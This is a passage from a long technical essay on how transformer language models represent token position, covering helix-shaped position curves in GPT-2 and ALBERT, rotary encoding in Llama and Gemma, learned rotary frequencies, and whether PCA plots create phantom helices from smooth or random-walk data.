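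This derivation describes an ideal encoding and does not prove that training finds it. It also assumes that the mix of words varies with position, which is reasonable for single sentences, where the first word is often "the" or "I". OpenAI trained GPT-2 on long web pages. If it cut them into blocks at arbitrary points, position 300 would hold nearly the same mix of words as position 700. The Hellinger distances would then have translation symmetry only because they were all close to zero, and the ideal position vectors would shrink toward a single point. Any variation in the mix would probably be near the start of a text, which would break the symmetry.

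The measurements give little support either. Cirrincione compared the Hellinger distances in SST-2, a collection of short excerpts from film reviews, with the distances between BERT's position vectors. The correlation was 0.168, so one accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. This is a weak test, because BERT had learned its vectors mostly from other text. But SST-2 also fits poorly with the assumption that the Hellinger distance increases steadily with separation. If it did, an encoding that reproduced the SST-2 distances exactly would always give the nearer of two positions the more similar vector, but such an encoding gave it the less similar vector in 22 per cent of comparisons.

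Cirrincione's error measure, called stress, is 0 for a perfect fit and 272 for the sinusoidal encoding on SST-2. This value is a poor measure of how well the shape fits, because stress also penalises differences in scale. Sinusoidal vectors with 768 entries have a length of about 19.6, far more than the largest possible Hellinger distance of 1.41.

A more promising candidate is how much one token helps to predict another, which depends mainly on the distance between them, as the first explanation assumes. An attention head that uses position would then do best with positional scores that depend only on distance:

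(Q pᵢ) · (K pⱼ) ≈ s(i − j)

The table of these ideal scores could replace M. Waves are the natural building blocks of any such table, so a head with few dimensions would approximate it best with position vectors made of waves. On this account, the symmetry comes from the text and reaches the position table through attention. The third explanation therefore depends on the first.

Proving this would not be easy. GPT-2 small has 144 heads that share one position table, and each head may need a different function s. Adding a constant to a row of scores does not change the softmax output, so many different score tables give the same attention. The causal mask also leaves almost half of each score table unused. Jelassi (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, proved a related result for a simplified image model whose attention depends only on position. Training the model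 to classify images led it to learn their spatial structure, although other solutions would have classified them equally well. The proof does not settle whether a language model's position vectors must be waves.

Even with a complete proof, the frequencies would depend on the kernel. With an exponential kernel, the slowest waves are always the strongest. Song and Zhong found a tendency in this direction in GPT-2, whose positional means contain more low frequencies than the sinusoidal encoding and occupy fewer dimensions. But the open-ended exponential kernel puts only 74 per cent of the variance in the top three components when σ = 1, and no value of σ brings the share above about 83 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent in GPT-2 small. A kernel with a rounded peak could reach that figure, because it needs fewer fast waves than a kernel with a sharp peak.

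A helix with several turns is harder to obtain because it needs a strong wave at one higher frequency and weaker waves at the frequencies just below it. This requires a kernel that rises and falls with distance. To produce the main frequencies of albert-base-v2, the kernel would need several such rhythms, including one that repeats every 34 tokens, and ordinary prose has no obvious feature that repeats at that interval. Translation symmetry can therefore explain why the components of a position curve are waves, but the number of turns in the helix needs a separate cause. The waves are also only weak evidence for the symmetry, because PCA can produce similar waves from other smooth curves.

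### The ends of the context window

GPT-2's positions have a first and a last member, unlike the months. Shifting every position forward by one would move position 1023 out of the table, so shifts do not map the set of positions onto itself, and the theorem of Storan and colleagues does not apply. Reversal is the only rearrangement of a row of positions that preserves all distances, and the causal mask prevents it from being a symmetry of the model.

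The mask also leaves tokens near the start with little context. Predictions there are less certain, so treating early positions differently could help the model even if the language is the same everywhere. Large distances are rare in training. Each block of 1,024 tokens contains 1,023 pairs of neighbours but only 24 pairs that are 1,000 tokens apart, and each of those 24 links one of the first 24 tokens to one of the last 24. Text statistics can therefore determine the kernel well at short distances but poorly at long ones.

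In the open-ended solution, the ends of the window change a wave by only a fraction of a turn. This is negligible for a wave that makes 49 turns over the window but large for one that makes a single turn. The assumption of translation symmetry is therefore least secure for the slow waves that dominate the usual plots of GPT-2's position vectors.

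## Rotary encodings: geometry fixed by the architecture

GPT-2 has to learn translation symmetry during training, and its position table is only approximately symmetric. Rotary encoding builds the symmetry into every attention score. A model with rotary encoding has no position table, so there is no learned curve to plot at the input. Its designers choose the circles and their rotation speeds before training begins.

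This makes rotary models a useful comparison for the three explanations. If attention heads get relative position from the architecture, they do not need a curve in the residual stream for that purpose, so a curve that appears there probably has another cause.

### Why the score depends only on distance

Rotary encoding acts inside each attention head, after the matrices Q and K have produced a query and a key. It divides both vectors into pairs of entries and treats each pair as a point in a plane. In plane m, it turns the query at position i by the angle θₘi and the key at position j by the angle θₘj, where

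θₘ = b^(−2m/d), for m = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

Here d is the number of entries in the query, and b is a constant called the base, usually 10,000. These are the same speeds as in the sinusoidal encoding.

Suppose that before the rotation the query has length |qₘ| in this plane and points at the angle αₘ, while the key has length |kₘ| and points at the angle βₘ. The rotation changes the angles to αₘ + θₘi and βₘ + θₘj and leaves the lengths alone. The inner product in a plane is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so adding up the planes gives

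score(i, j) = Σₘ |qₘ| |kₘ| cos(αₘ − βₘ + θₘ(i − j))

The score depends on the positions only through their difference, i − j. If the same query and key both move 500 positions further into the text, their score does not change. With learned or sinusoidal vectors, Q and K act on the position signal and can break this symmetry. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors after Q and K have acted, so the trained matrices cannot break it.

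EleutherAI credits the method to Jianlin Su and derives the rotation from the symmetry. Suppose a rule changes a two-entry vector according to its position, leaves it unchanged at position 0, and makes inner products depend on position only through distance. Two vectors at the same position are always at distance 0, so their inner product must be the same at every position, and the rule cannot change any vector's length. Comparing positions one step apart shows that the angle must change by the same amount at each step, so within a plane the rule must be a steady rotation. The sines and cosines in the first explanation came from a similar argument about position vectors. Neither argument applies to methods such as ALiBi, which change the attention score directly.

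### A curve on a product of circles

As a fixed key moves from position to position, it travels around a circle in each plane, with a radius equal to the key's length in that plane. The combined path lies on a product of circles, called a torus. With two planes, the torus is a surface like that of a ring doughnut. Meta's Llama 2 7B divides 4,096 entries among 32 heads, so each head has 128 entries and 64 planes. A key then follows a one-dimensional path over a 64-dimensional torus in a 128-dimensional space. The key's total length never changes, so the path also lies on a sphere.

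The inner product of the same key at positions i and j is

k(i) · k(j) = Σₘ |kₘ|² cos θₘ(i − j)

The Gram matrix of this curve is exactly constant along its diagonals, whereas those of BERT and its relatives are only approximately so. If the key has length 1 in every plane, the inner products equal those of a sinusoidal encoding with the same number of entries.

A plane completes a turn every 2π/θₘ tokens. With 64 planes, the periods are as follows:

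| Plane | Tokens per turn, base 10,000 | Tokens per turn, base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 17th | 63 | 167 |
| 33rd | 628 | 4,443 |
| 49th | 6,283 | about 118,000 |
| 64th | about 54,000 | about 2.6 million |

The fastest plane rotates at the same speed with either base, because any base raised to the power 0 is 1. A larger base spreads the periods of the other planes over a wider range. In a text of 8,192 tokens, 50 of the 64 planes complete at least one turn with base 10,000, but only 35 do with base 500,000.

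A curve on this torus can look like a helix. With base 10,000, the 33rd plane makes just over three turns in 2,048 tokens, while the slowest plane covers only about 14 degrees, a nearly straight arc. A key with all its length in these two planes would therefore circle in the 33rd and advance along the arc in the slowest. The advance would be small unless the key were several times longer in the slowest plane than in the 33rd. Whether any key traces such a curve depends on training.

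### What training can still change

The design fixes which entries form a plane and how fast vectors rotate in each plane. Training sets Q and K, which determine the length and starting angle of each query and key in each plane. A head makes almost no use of a plane if its queries or keys have very little length there.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, write each plane's contribution as

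aₘ cos θₘ(i − j) + bₘ sin θₘ(i − j)

where the query and key together set aₘ and bₘ. A head's preference for certain distances is therefore a sum of waves whose frequencies the designers chose and whose strengths the model learned. In the third explanation, by contrast, the statistics of the training text would have to supply the frequencies.

In GPT-2, all tokens share a single position curve, whereas in a rotary model each key traces its own curve in each head. The rotary curves do not enter the residual stream directly, because the head uses the rotated queries and keys only to compute attention weights. The information it averages and adds to the stream comes from separate vectors, called values, which it does not rotate.

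### Fast and slow planes in Gemma 7B

*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) investigates which planes a trained model uses. It tests Gemma 7B, a Google language model with 128 planes per head, on ten quotations from Shakespeare and measures the average length of the queries and keys in each plane. The product of the two lengths is the largest contribution a plane can make to the score.

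In every layer, the slowest planes had by far the greatest lengths. The fast planes were noticeably active mainly in the first and last layers. The value vectors lacked this pattern, which suggests that the rotation causes it. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with those for Gemma.

Two of the 16 heads in Gemma's first layer relied heavily on the fast planes. Each token attended to itself in one head and to the previous token in the other, regardless of the words. Barbero and colleagues prove that rotary encoding can make such a pattern as sharp as desired. The previous-token head in their proof uses the rotation from the first explanation, with identical keys at every position, and they report that Gemma's heads approximate this construction.

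The fastest plane turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token. At strength 1, its score falls from 1 at the target to 0.54 one position away. But after 44 tokens the plane has almost returned to its starting angle, so a token that far from the target would score almost as high as the target. Using more planes removes this ambiguity, as with the circles in the first explanation. If a head uses the ten fastest of Gemma's 128 planes with equal strength, the score is 10 at the target, 7.3 one position away and 0.6 at a distance of 44.

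Barbero and colleagues suggest that the slow planes carry information about meaning. Vectors in a slow plane barely rotate from one position to the next, so a query and key that match in content still match when their tokens are hundreds of positions apart. In a fast plane, moving one token by a single position can undo the match.

One head in Gemma appears to combine fast and slow planes. The token after an apostrophe attends to the apostrophe, and all other tokens attend to the marker at the start of the text. The fast planes restrict the head to the previous token, while a band of slow planes seems to direct attention to the start marker when the previous token is not an apostrophe.

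The evidence for what the slow planes do is less direct than for positional heads. Length gives only an upper limit on a plane's contribution, and even a large contribution has no effect after the softmax if it is the same for all of a token's scores.

Zhou and colleagues provide some further support from two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A minority of heads specialise in finding related text far back in the context. A trained 16-dimensional summary of these heads' queries and keys was enough to find over 90 per cent of the relevant tokens. But they computed the summary before rotating the vectors. The result shows that long-range matching needs few dimensions and little position information, but it does not show that those dimensions lie in the slow planes.

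### Does attention have to fade with distance?

People often say that rotary encoding makes attention decay with distance, which is correct for a query and key that point the same way before rotation. As the distance grows, the planes' rotation angles differ more and their cosines begin to cancel. With 64 planes of equal strength and base 10,000, the score at a distance of 10 tokens is about two-thirds of its value at distance 0. Su and colleagues offered this decay as a reason for the design, and later researchers used it to justify raising the base.

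When a query and key start in opposite directions, their score is lowest at distance 0 and rises as they rotate in each plane. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any nonzero query and any chosen distance, there is a key whose score with that query is highest at exactly that distance. The proof turns the key in each plane by an angle that the rotation at the chosen distance cancels.

They also show that if the entries of the query and key are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the average score is zero at every distance. The whole distribution of scores is also the same at every distance, because rotating such a vector does not change its distribution. This is stronger evidence than the zero average, which would still allow the scores to shrink in size.

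Neither result is enough to predict how a real model behaves, because trained queries and keys are not random. Gemma's previous-token head gives a token less attention at distance 0 than at distance 1, which could not happen if attention always decayed from distance 0. The architecture therefore allows decay but does not require it, so a rotary model's preference for recent text comes at least partly from training.

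Even slow planes eventually turn far enough to spoil a match in content. With base 10,000, the slowest of 64 planes makes more than two full turns over 128,000 tokens, but with base 500,000 it turns only about 18 degrees. Barbero and colleagues think this is why Llama 3, which handles texts of that length, works better with the larger base.

They tested the idea by training 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with the rotation removed from some planes. The table gives the models' perplexity on two text collections. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

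| Encoding | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Rotary, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Rotary, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Base 10,000, fastest quarter not rotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Base 10,000, slowest quarter not rotated | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Base 10,000, slowest three-quarters not rotated | 4.530 | 6.511 |

Stopping the slowest quarter of the rotations improved perplexity by about half a per cent on Wiki and made practically no difference on FlanV2. This suggests that the model does not need the slowest rotations for texts of up to about 8,000 tokens, the most the models processed at a time. The experiment is weaker evidence about longer texts.

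### What happens when a model can train the frequencies

Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, let training adjust the speed of each plane. They multiplied every frequency by its own factor:

new θₘ = e^(aₘ) θₘ

Each aₘ starts at 0, so the model begins with ordinary rotary encoding. All layers and heads share the factors, and each head had 32 planes, so the method added only 32 trainable numbers to models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters.

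Most of the models were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. With base 10,000, 11 of the 32 planes never complete a turn over that length. During training, the fastest planes kept close to their original periods but turned slightly faster, those in the middle slowed down, and the slowest almost stopped. When the researchers trained on longer texts, the slowing began at longer periods. Barbero and colleagues made a similar change by hand, stopping the slow planes.

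Unlike the others, one plane made a large contribution to the score that depended almost entirely on distance, and its period was about 2.2 times the training length. This held in six models, with training lengths of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. For the shortest length, the period is about 4,500 tokens. Ordinary rotary models of the same size had no dominant plane, and their positional contributions were much smaller and spread over several planes.

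Within the training length, the dominant plane lowers the scores of distant tokens. Its contribution follows the negative half of a wave, and this half spans about 1.1 times the training length, so the penalty should be greatest at a little over half the training length and then weaken. This is a learned preference for nearby text, but it doesn't follow the steady decay usually claimed for rotary encoding.

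The dominant plane covers just under half a turn within the training text, whereas GPT-2's helix comes round to the same side more than once. The plane more closely resembles the slowest wave in the third explanation, which also makes less than a full turn when the sequence has two ends. But the comparison is loose, because the plane describes preferences in attention scores and the theory describes vectors for words.

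The frequencies were similar across model sizes and, at 217 million parameters, across three random seeds. But every run began with the same set of frequencies, and those of the fast planes hardly changed, so this agreement does not show that training would find the same values from any starting point.

Training the frequencies gave small but consistent gains. At 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary rotary encoding would need about 3.4 per cent more computation to match the version with trained frequencies, compared with about 7 per cent at the smallest size. The 3.4 per cent figure is extrapolated from the trend across the ordinary rotary models, because none of them predicted text as well as the largest model with trained frequencies. At 217 million parameters, the worst of three runs with trained frequencies beat the best of three ordinary runs. The largest models had one run each.

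To separate the effect of the final frequencies from that of learning them, Karypis and colleagues trained a new model with its frequencies fixed from the start at those learned by a 217-million-parameter model. The new model achieved 64 per cent of the improvement, while stopping the slowest quarter of the planes by hand produced 10 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the frequencies themselves, and the rest seems to require that they change while the other weights are learning.

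The learned frequencies are also closely tuned to the training length. On longer texts, the dominant plane enters the positive half of its wave and starts to increase attention to very distant tokens. Perplexity then rises sharply, and faster than in a model with ordinary rotary encoding. Slowing only that plane prevents this sharp rise.

### Position in the residual streams of Llama and BLOOM

Rotary encoding adds nothing to the residual stream, but the stream still ends up containing information about absolute position. Song and Zhong calculated positional means for Llama 2 7B and BLOOM 560M, a multilingual model that uses ALiBi's distance penalties. Neither model has position vectors. The table compares their positional means with those of GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, using the first 512 positions.

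| | GPT-2 small | BLOOM 560M | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position method | Learned table | Distance penalties | Rotary |
| Relative norm at the input | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Relative norm, average over layers | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Directions above noise, average over layers | 11.4 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| Stable rank at the input | 2.1 | 8.3 | 52.2 |
| Stable rank in later layers | 1.5–2.2 | 1.0–1.3 | 1.0–1.4 |

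At the input, BLOOM and Llama 2 have almost no positional signal. Their positional means there are averages of the embeddings of whichever words occurred at each position, which explains why they are small and why Llama 2's spread over so many directions. In later layers, the means stand out from noise in about as many directions as GPT-2's. Song and Zhong describe the positional means of the models they studied as continuous and often spiral.

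The signal is much weaker than in GPT-2. In Llama 2 it also depends on the text, with an average relative norm of 0.07 on Wikipedia articles and 0.21 on code. The first explanation predicts a weaker signal in models whose heads get distance information elsewhere, but this evidence is only suggestive because the three models also differ in size and training data.

The shape also differs. GPT-2's stable rank is close to 2 in most layers, and a circle has a stable rank of 2. In Llama 2 and BLOOM the stable rank is close to 1, so nearly all the variance of the positional mean lies in one direction, and any bending in their position curves accounts for a small part of it.

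The causal mask can produce such a signal without any position vectors. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones, and every text begins with the same start marker. At position t, the marker receives a weight of 1/(t + 1). If s is the marker's value vector and v is the average value vector of ordinary tokens, the head's average output is

v + (s − v)/(t + 1)

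As t increases, this point moves along a straight line from s towards v. It is halfway there at position 1 and nine-tenths of the way at position 9, and all positions from 99 onwards lie in the last hundredth of the line. Successive positions therefore get closer together as t increases. The stable rank is 1.

Ning and colleagues' plots of the original LLaMA-7B look much like this. The team averaged vectors from the middle layers over 64 book passages of 2,048 tokens. In most pairs of the leading components, the early positions form a long tail that runs into a dense cloud of later ones. Pairs of later components show only a cloud. The researchers say they cannot tell from the plots whether rotary encoding causes the tail. They suggest that attention heads' outputs may simply become more alike as the number of earlier tokens grows, as in the example above.

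Rotary encoding could still shape the curve indirectly. The start marker is always at position 0, so its distance from any token equals that token's absolute position. The attention score between them is therefore a sum of sine waves that vary with the token's position. A head whose attention to the marker rises and falls with this score would add a signal to the residual stream that also oscillates with position. None of these measurements tests for this effect.

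Very long vectors may also distort the figures for Llama 2. Ning and colleagues found that the vector at position 0 in LLaMA-7B becomes extremely long for most tokens in the vocabulary, even though the model adds nothing to the input to mark that position. Song and Zhong leave out the first token, but in every layer they list after the input, the relative norm stays between 0.146 and 0.154 on OpenWebText, and the stable rank is 1.00 in several layers. A few extremely long vectors at other positions could cause this if they appeared early in the network and then remained almost unchanged. We could then learn little from the stable rank about the curve that the other tokens follow.

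The results for BLOOM are easier to interpret because its positional signal grows over several layers. Song and Zhong also gave BLOOM sequences of random tokens. The positional means still occupied about ten directions, and the lowest ten frequencies in each direction of their similarity table accounted for 95.6 per cent of its energy. The network can therefore produce a smooth curve from the mask, the distance penalties and its trained weights even when the input has no linguistic structure. The test does not remove the influence of language, because those weights were trained on ordinary text and code.

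Rotary encoding fixes the geometry of token position in the attention scores, but a network that uses it can still learn curved representations of other quantities it has to count. In Llama-3.1-8B, which uses rotary encoding, the representations of character counts lie near a helix.

### A helix from a fixed sinusoidal input

The sinusoidal encoding is an intermediate case, since its designers fix its geometry but the model adds it to the residual stream. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* examined a small transformer that translates Portuguese into English. The model has four encoder and four decoder layers and was trained on about 52,000 sentence pairs.

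The first 80 position vectors traced an arch when plotted along their top two components, and their variance was spread over many components. Training could not alter this curve at the input, but the encoder's layers turned it into a compact helix with three main components.

The averages in the decoder's final output again formed an arch, but the second decoder layer contained another helix. Both helices came from one small model, and its sentences varied in length, so the averages for later positions used fewer examples. Still, the result shows that a helix can appear without a learned position table, so an explanation based only on how GPT-2 trains the rows of its table would not cover this case.

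The paper argues that sines and cosines are the natural encoding because relationships between words should stay the same when a sentence moves further into a text. But the input already has that symmetry, so the symmetry cannot explain why the encoder compresses the curve into three components. The packing explanation may account for this, since a compact curve leaves more dimensions for the words. BERT's layers also compress their positional signal.

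### Current practice

Learned position tables are no longer the usual choice for language models. Karypis and colleagues describe rotary encoding as standard in modern models, and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 models discussed here all use it.

In 2021, EleutherAI compared position methods by training otherwise similar models. At about 1.4 billion parameters, validation loss was lower with rotary encoding (2.173) than with a learned table (2.240), and the rotary model learned about 30 per cent faster. With optimised code, rotating the vectors in every layer added only 1 to 3 per cent to the running time.

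Developers now adjust the geometry mainly to handle longer texts. One method is to raise the base before or during training, as Meta did for Llama 3. Another is to change the frequencies of a trained model. Positional interpolation, for example, slows the rotation so that a longer text stays within the range of angles used in training. More elaborate methods, such as YaRN, slow some planes more than others and also adjust how sharply the softmax concentrates attention.

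A further step is to leave some planes unrotated, so that they compare content without any direct effect of distance. The Gemma experiments and the trained frequencies both support doing this for the slowest planes. Removing position encoding from the whole model gave the worst perplexity in the Gemma comparison, so the evidence supports combining rotated and unrotated planes within a head.

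## Is the helix in the vectors or in the plot?

The first evidence for a helix in GPT-2 was a plot of three principal components. PCA turns almost any smooth sequence of vectors into waves, even if nothing in the sequence repeats. Even if training only made neighbouring position vectors similar, the plot would still show a regular, winding curve. In that case, the three explanations would account for more structure than the vectors contain.

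PCA with all components kept only rotates the set of vectors and leaves every distance unchanged, so it cannot create a shape that the vectors lack. But a three-dimensional plot keeps only three of the 768 components, and very different curves can look alike in it.

### Waves from a random walk

The standard example is a random walk, in which each vector is the previous one plus a random step:

x(t) = x(t − 1) + ξ(t)

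Researchers often plot a network's training by running PCA on its successive weights. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein wanted to know how much such plots reveal, so in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) they calculated the principal components of a long random walk in many dimensions.

In many dimensions, the independent steps of a random walk are almost perpendicular to one another. If each step has length 1, the squared distance between positions i and j is close to |i − j|, the number of steps between them. The distance therefore depends almost entirely on how many steps separate the positions, as it does for evenly spaced points on a helix, although the walk has no period.

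The components come from the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, after PCA has subtracted the average vector. The inverse of this matrix is simpler to work with (leaving aside the constant list, which PCA removes). It replaces each entry u(t) of a list with 2u(t) − u(t − 1) − u(t + 1). For a wave, this gives

2 cos ωt − cos ω(t − 1) − cos ω(t + 1) = 2(1 − cos ω) cos ωt

so the wave is an eigenvector. The Gram matrix has the reciprocal eigenvalue, which is close to 1/ω² for a slow wave. At each end of the walk one neighbour is missing, and the equation holds there only if the wave is level. A wave over n positions is level at both ends if it makes a whole number k of half-cycles, so ω = πk/n and the eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k holds this share of the variance:

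6/(π²k²)

The first three components of a random walk are cosines of one, two and three half-cycles, and they account for about 61, 15 and 7 per cent of the variance. Their total of 83 per cent is not far below the 90 per cent reported for GPT-2 small. It is also the upper limit for the exponential kernel in the third explanation, because that kernel's curve approaches a random walk as the kernel widens.

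Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also give a formula for a slightly smoother walk, one with momentum, in which each step keeps a fixed fraction of the previous step and adds new noise. For 1,024 positions and a fraction of 0.975, the top three components hold about 90 per cent of the variance, which closes the gap. The share of variance is therefore not evidence of a helix.

The plot can also make a random walk look like one turn of a loosely wound helix. The walk's first component runs steadily from one end to the other, like the helix's axis, while the second and third trace a single loop.

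The calculation assumes far more dimensions than steps, but GPT-2 small has 1,024 positions in 768 dimensions. This matters little, because when Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 1,000 dimensions, the curves were noisier but had the same shapes. A commenter on the forum post *the purposeful drunkard* reports that the first component tends to hold at least 61 per cent of the variance regardless of the number of dimensions and steps.

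The frayed early end of the OpenAI helices also has a counterpart in random walks. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that walks with shrinking steps have long tails in PCA plots, and the early position vectors in the OpenAI models are further apart than the later ones.

The same problem occurs in other fields. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, showed that a few principal components can explain nearly all the variation in economic-style data that drift over time but have no common factors. The standard statistical criteria for counting factors wrongly indicate common factors in such data, just as people do when they judge by eye.

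In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) called the waves "phantom oscillations" in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, explain that PCA produces them when signals are smooth or are shifted copies of one another. Slow waves describe such signals efficiently, whatever produced the signals. Methods designed to detect rotation can also mislead. Dyer and Kording note that one of them, jPCA, can find rotations that do not exist.

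### Song and Zhong's theorem

Song and Zhong proved a more general result about the positional means they measured in GPT-2 and other models. Let G be the table of cosine similarities between the positional means at T positions. Their Theorem 1 states that for any whole numbers k, up to T, and m, there is a k-by-k matrix B such that

(1/T) ‖G − (FB)(FB)ᵀ‖ ≤ 6D/(8k)ᵐ

The columns of F are the k slowest cosine waves, so each row of FB is a point in k dimensions whose coordinates are mixtures of slow waves. (FB)(FB)ᵀ is the Gram matrix of these points, and ‖·‖ is the most a matrix can stretch a unit vector. D measures roughness. To compute D, Song and Zhong extend the table with mirror images of itself, take differences between neighbouring entries m times in each direction, scale them by the number of positions, and find the largest.

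If the table is smooth, D is moderate and the bound shrinks quickly as k grows. With m = 2, doubling the number of waves divides the bound by four. A smooth table must therefore be close to the Gram matrix of a low-dimensional curve made of slow waves. The theorem does not assume a helix, a period or any property of language.

The bound gives little information about exact numbers of dimensions. For a circle that makes one turn over the text, D is about 39 when m = 1, so ten waves give a bound of about 3. The left-hand side is already at most 1 when B is zero, so the bound is uninformative here, even though a circle needs only two dimensions. The theorem explains the general kind of shape but does not predict GPT-2's 90 per cent.

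The smoothness is real, since Song and Zhong measured it directly on the similarity table, without PCA. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies in each direction accounted for 95.4 per cent of the table's energy. In a small transformer they trained on addition problems, even the ten lowest accounted for only about half, so a model may or may not learn smoothness. Song and Zhong go further than the theorem supports when they call the resulting shape a "spiral".

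### Pairs of equal frequency

A helix with N turns has two components that each complete N cycles. They stay a quarter of a cycle apart throughout and hold about the same variance. In a random walk, each component has a different frequency, and the slower ones hold more variance. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, describe phantom oscillations in the same terms.

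Paired components do not prove that there is a helix. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's method also gives pairs of sines and cosines, with one turn, two turns, three turns and so on, for a random walk that returns to its starting point. Shifted copies of a single signal can produce pairs as well. Konstantin (2012) generated a list of random values, shifted 1,000 copies of it by random amounts, and ran PCA on them. The components were waves even though the list had no period. If the entries of a position table were shifted copies of one pattern, the position curve would still wind around circles, but no single entry would have to be a sine wave.

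The frequencies that are missing tell us more than the pairs do:

| Sequence | Turns made by the leading waves | Variance in top three components |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | ½, 1, 1½, 2, … | 83% |
| Closed random walk | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, … | 68% |
| Ideal helix with four turns | 4, 4, and a steady axis | 100% |
| albert-base-v2 | 1, 5, 15 and 49, in pairs | 44% |

The ALBERT model differs from both walks. Its top two components trace nearly a full circle, whereas those of an ordinary random walk trace a parabola. A closed walk would also give a circle, but its next waves would make 2 and 3 turns instead of ALBERT's 5 and 15. The strongest evidence is ALBERT's fastest wave, which makes 49 turns. Ten components hold practically all the variance in albert-base-v2, so this wave must be among them. In an ordinary random walk, it would rank 98th and hold about 0.006 per cent of the variance.

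The low variance shares support the same conclusion. The top three components hold between 27 and 50 per cent of the variance in the eight ALBERT models, well below the figure for either walk, because fast waves account for a substantial part of the variance in these models. A low share alone would not be enough evidence, since disorder could also produce one.

For GPT-2, counting the turns in the plot is a rougher version of the test. The top three components of a random walk produce only one loop, but GPT-2 small's curve goes around more than once. Extra turns require a faster wave to hold more variance than some of the slower ones, whereas in the phantom pattern the slower waves hold more. The Stanford models' curves have more turns, so they depart further from this pattern. A full test would give the frequency and phase of each component, because two waves of slightly different frequency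 can look like a pair over part of the text.

GPT-2's stable rank is less useful. At the input it is close to 2, the value for a circle, compared with 1.64 for a random walk. But a smooth curve without any period can also reach 2 if its lowest-frequency waves happen to have the right amplitudes.

### Similarity before PCA

PCA cannot be responsible for a pattern that is already present before anyone applies it. In a random walk that starts at the origin, two positions i < j share their first i steps, so their cosine similarity is

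i/√(ij) = √(i/j)

Position 100 has a similarity of 0.5 to position 400 and 0.33 to position 900. The similarity falls with distance and never rises again or becomes negative.

In GPT-2, by contrast, Luo and Love found that the cosine similarity between position vectors rises and falls with distance at every model size. Wang and Chen had found the same in the one size they examined. Neither result uses PCA, and the sine-like waves in individual entries of GPT-2 small's position vectors do not depend on it either. The similarity pattern is the strongest reply to the sceptical argument, because a random walk can produce a similar three-dimensional plot but not this pattern.

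A single rise in similarity would be weaker evidence of rotation. A smooth curve confined to a few dimensions must eventually pass near directions it has already visited, and the similarity then rises without any regular period. Ringing can also produce a rise. A true rotation differs in that the rises come at regular distances, wherever in the text one starts.

Luo and Love averaged the similarity over all pairs of positions at each distance, which tends to cancel irregular returns. The averages are least reliable at the longest distances, where there are few pairs.

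Luo and Love also examined models with GPT-2 small's design trained on neuroscience articles. The similarity between positional embeddings fell weakly with distance up to about 450 tokens, became negative and then returned to zero. This pattern differed from that of an untrained embedding table, so training had organised the vectors, but a single dip does not show that the pattern repeats.

The same test excludes BERT, RoBERTa and most of the OPT models, none of which has periodic similarity like GPT-2's. Their plots would be a useful comparison. If the three-component plot of OPT-125M also resembled a helix, the resemblance in GPT-2's plot would add very little evidence beyond what the similarities already provide.

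Luo and Love ask whether the oscillations are "beneficial or artifacts". By "artifacts" they mean artifacts of training, which can be present in the vectors and still be useless to the model.

### Shuffled and smoothed controls

As a control, shuffling the position vectors shows only that they follow one another in an orderly way, as they would on any smooth curve. PCA ignores the order of the vectors, so it finds the same components and the same shares of variance after shuffling, and GPT-2 small's figure of 90 per cent would not change. Only the line joining successive positions would become tangled.

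A table of independent random numbers is an even weaker baseline. For a table the size of GPT-2 small's, standard random-matrix theory predicts that the top three components contain about 1.3 per cent of the variance. A higher share rules out an untrained table but not a random walk.

A fairer comparison is smoothed noise, made by averaging the rows of a random table with their neighbours until similarity falls off with distance about as fast as in the real table. After running the same PCA on many such tables, one would count a component of the real table as periodic only if it had more variance at its frequency than nearly all of the smoothed tables did.

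Climate researchers have long used a test of this kind. In *Monte Carlo SSA*, Allen and Smith compared the oscillations that a relative of PCA finds in climate records with those it finds in noise where each value depends partly on earlier ones. The evidence for slow oscillations in two temperature records was much weaker than researchers had believed, but several faster oscillations in an index of the El Niño cycle passed the test.

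Wennberg and Henter compared position vectors with word vectors and with the sinusoidal encoding, neither of which is smoothed noise. For ALBERT, the random-walk formula partly makes up for the missing comparison, because a wave with 49 turns is far from what the formula predicts. A proper comparison with smoothed noise would be more informative for GPT-2, whose waves are slower.

Kitouni and colleagues faced the same objection to a helix they found. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, with one learned vector for each number of protons and each number of neutrons. The vectors formed a helix when plotted in three components. Keeping only a few components preserved most of the accuracy, which shows that the network uses those dimensions but not that the curve is a helix, because the leading components of any smooth curve contain most of what distinguishes its points.

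Kitouni and colleagues have other evidence that bears more directly on the shape. The vectors for even and odd numbers of protons were separate, and smoothness cannot produce this pattern because it alternates at every step. They also fitted a helix to the vectors and changed its dimensions. Making the helix longer shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, while making it wider sharpened their downward curves. They fitted only the part of the plot that looked most like a helix, so this result supports a description of that part better than a claim about the whole curve.

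### How much of a helix remains

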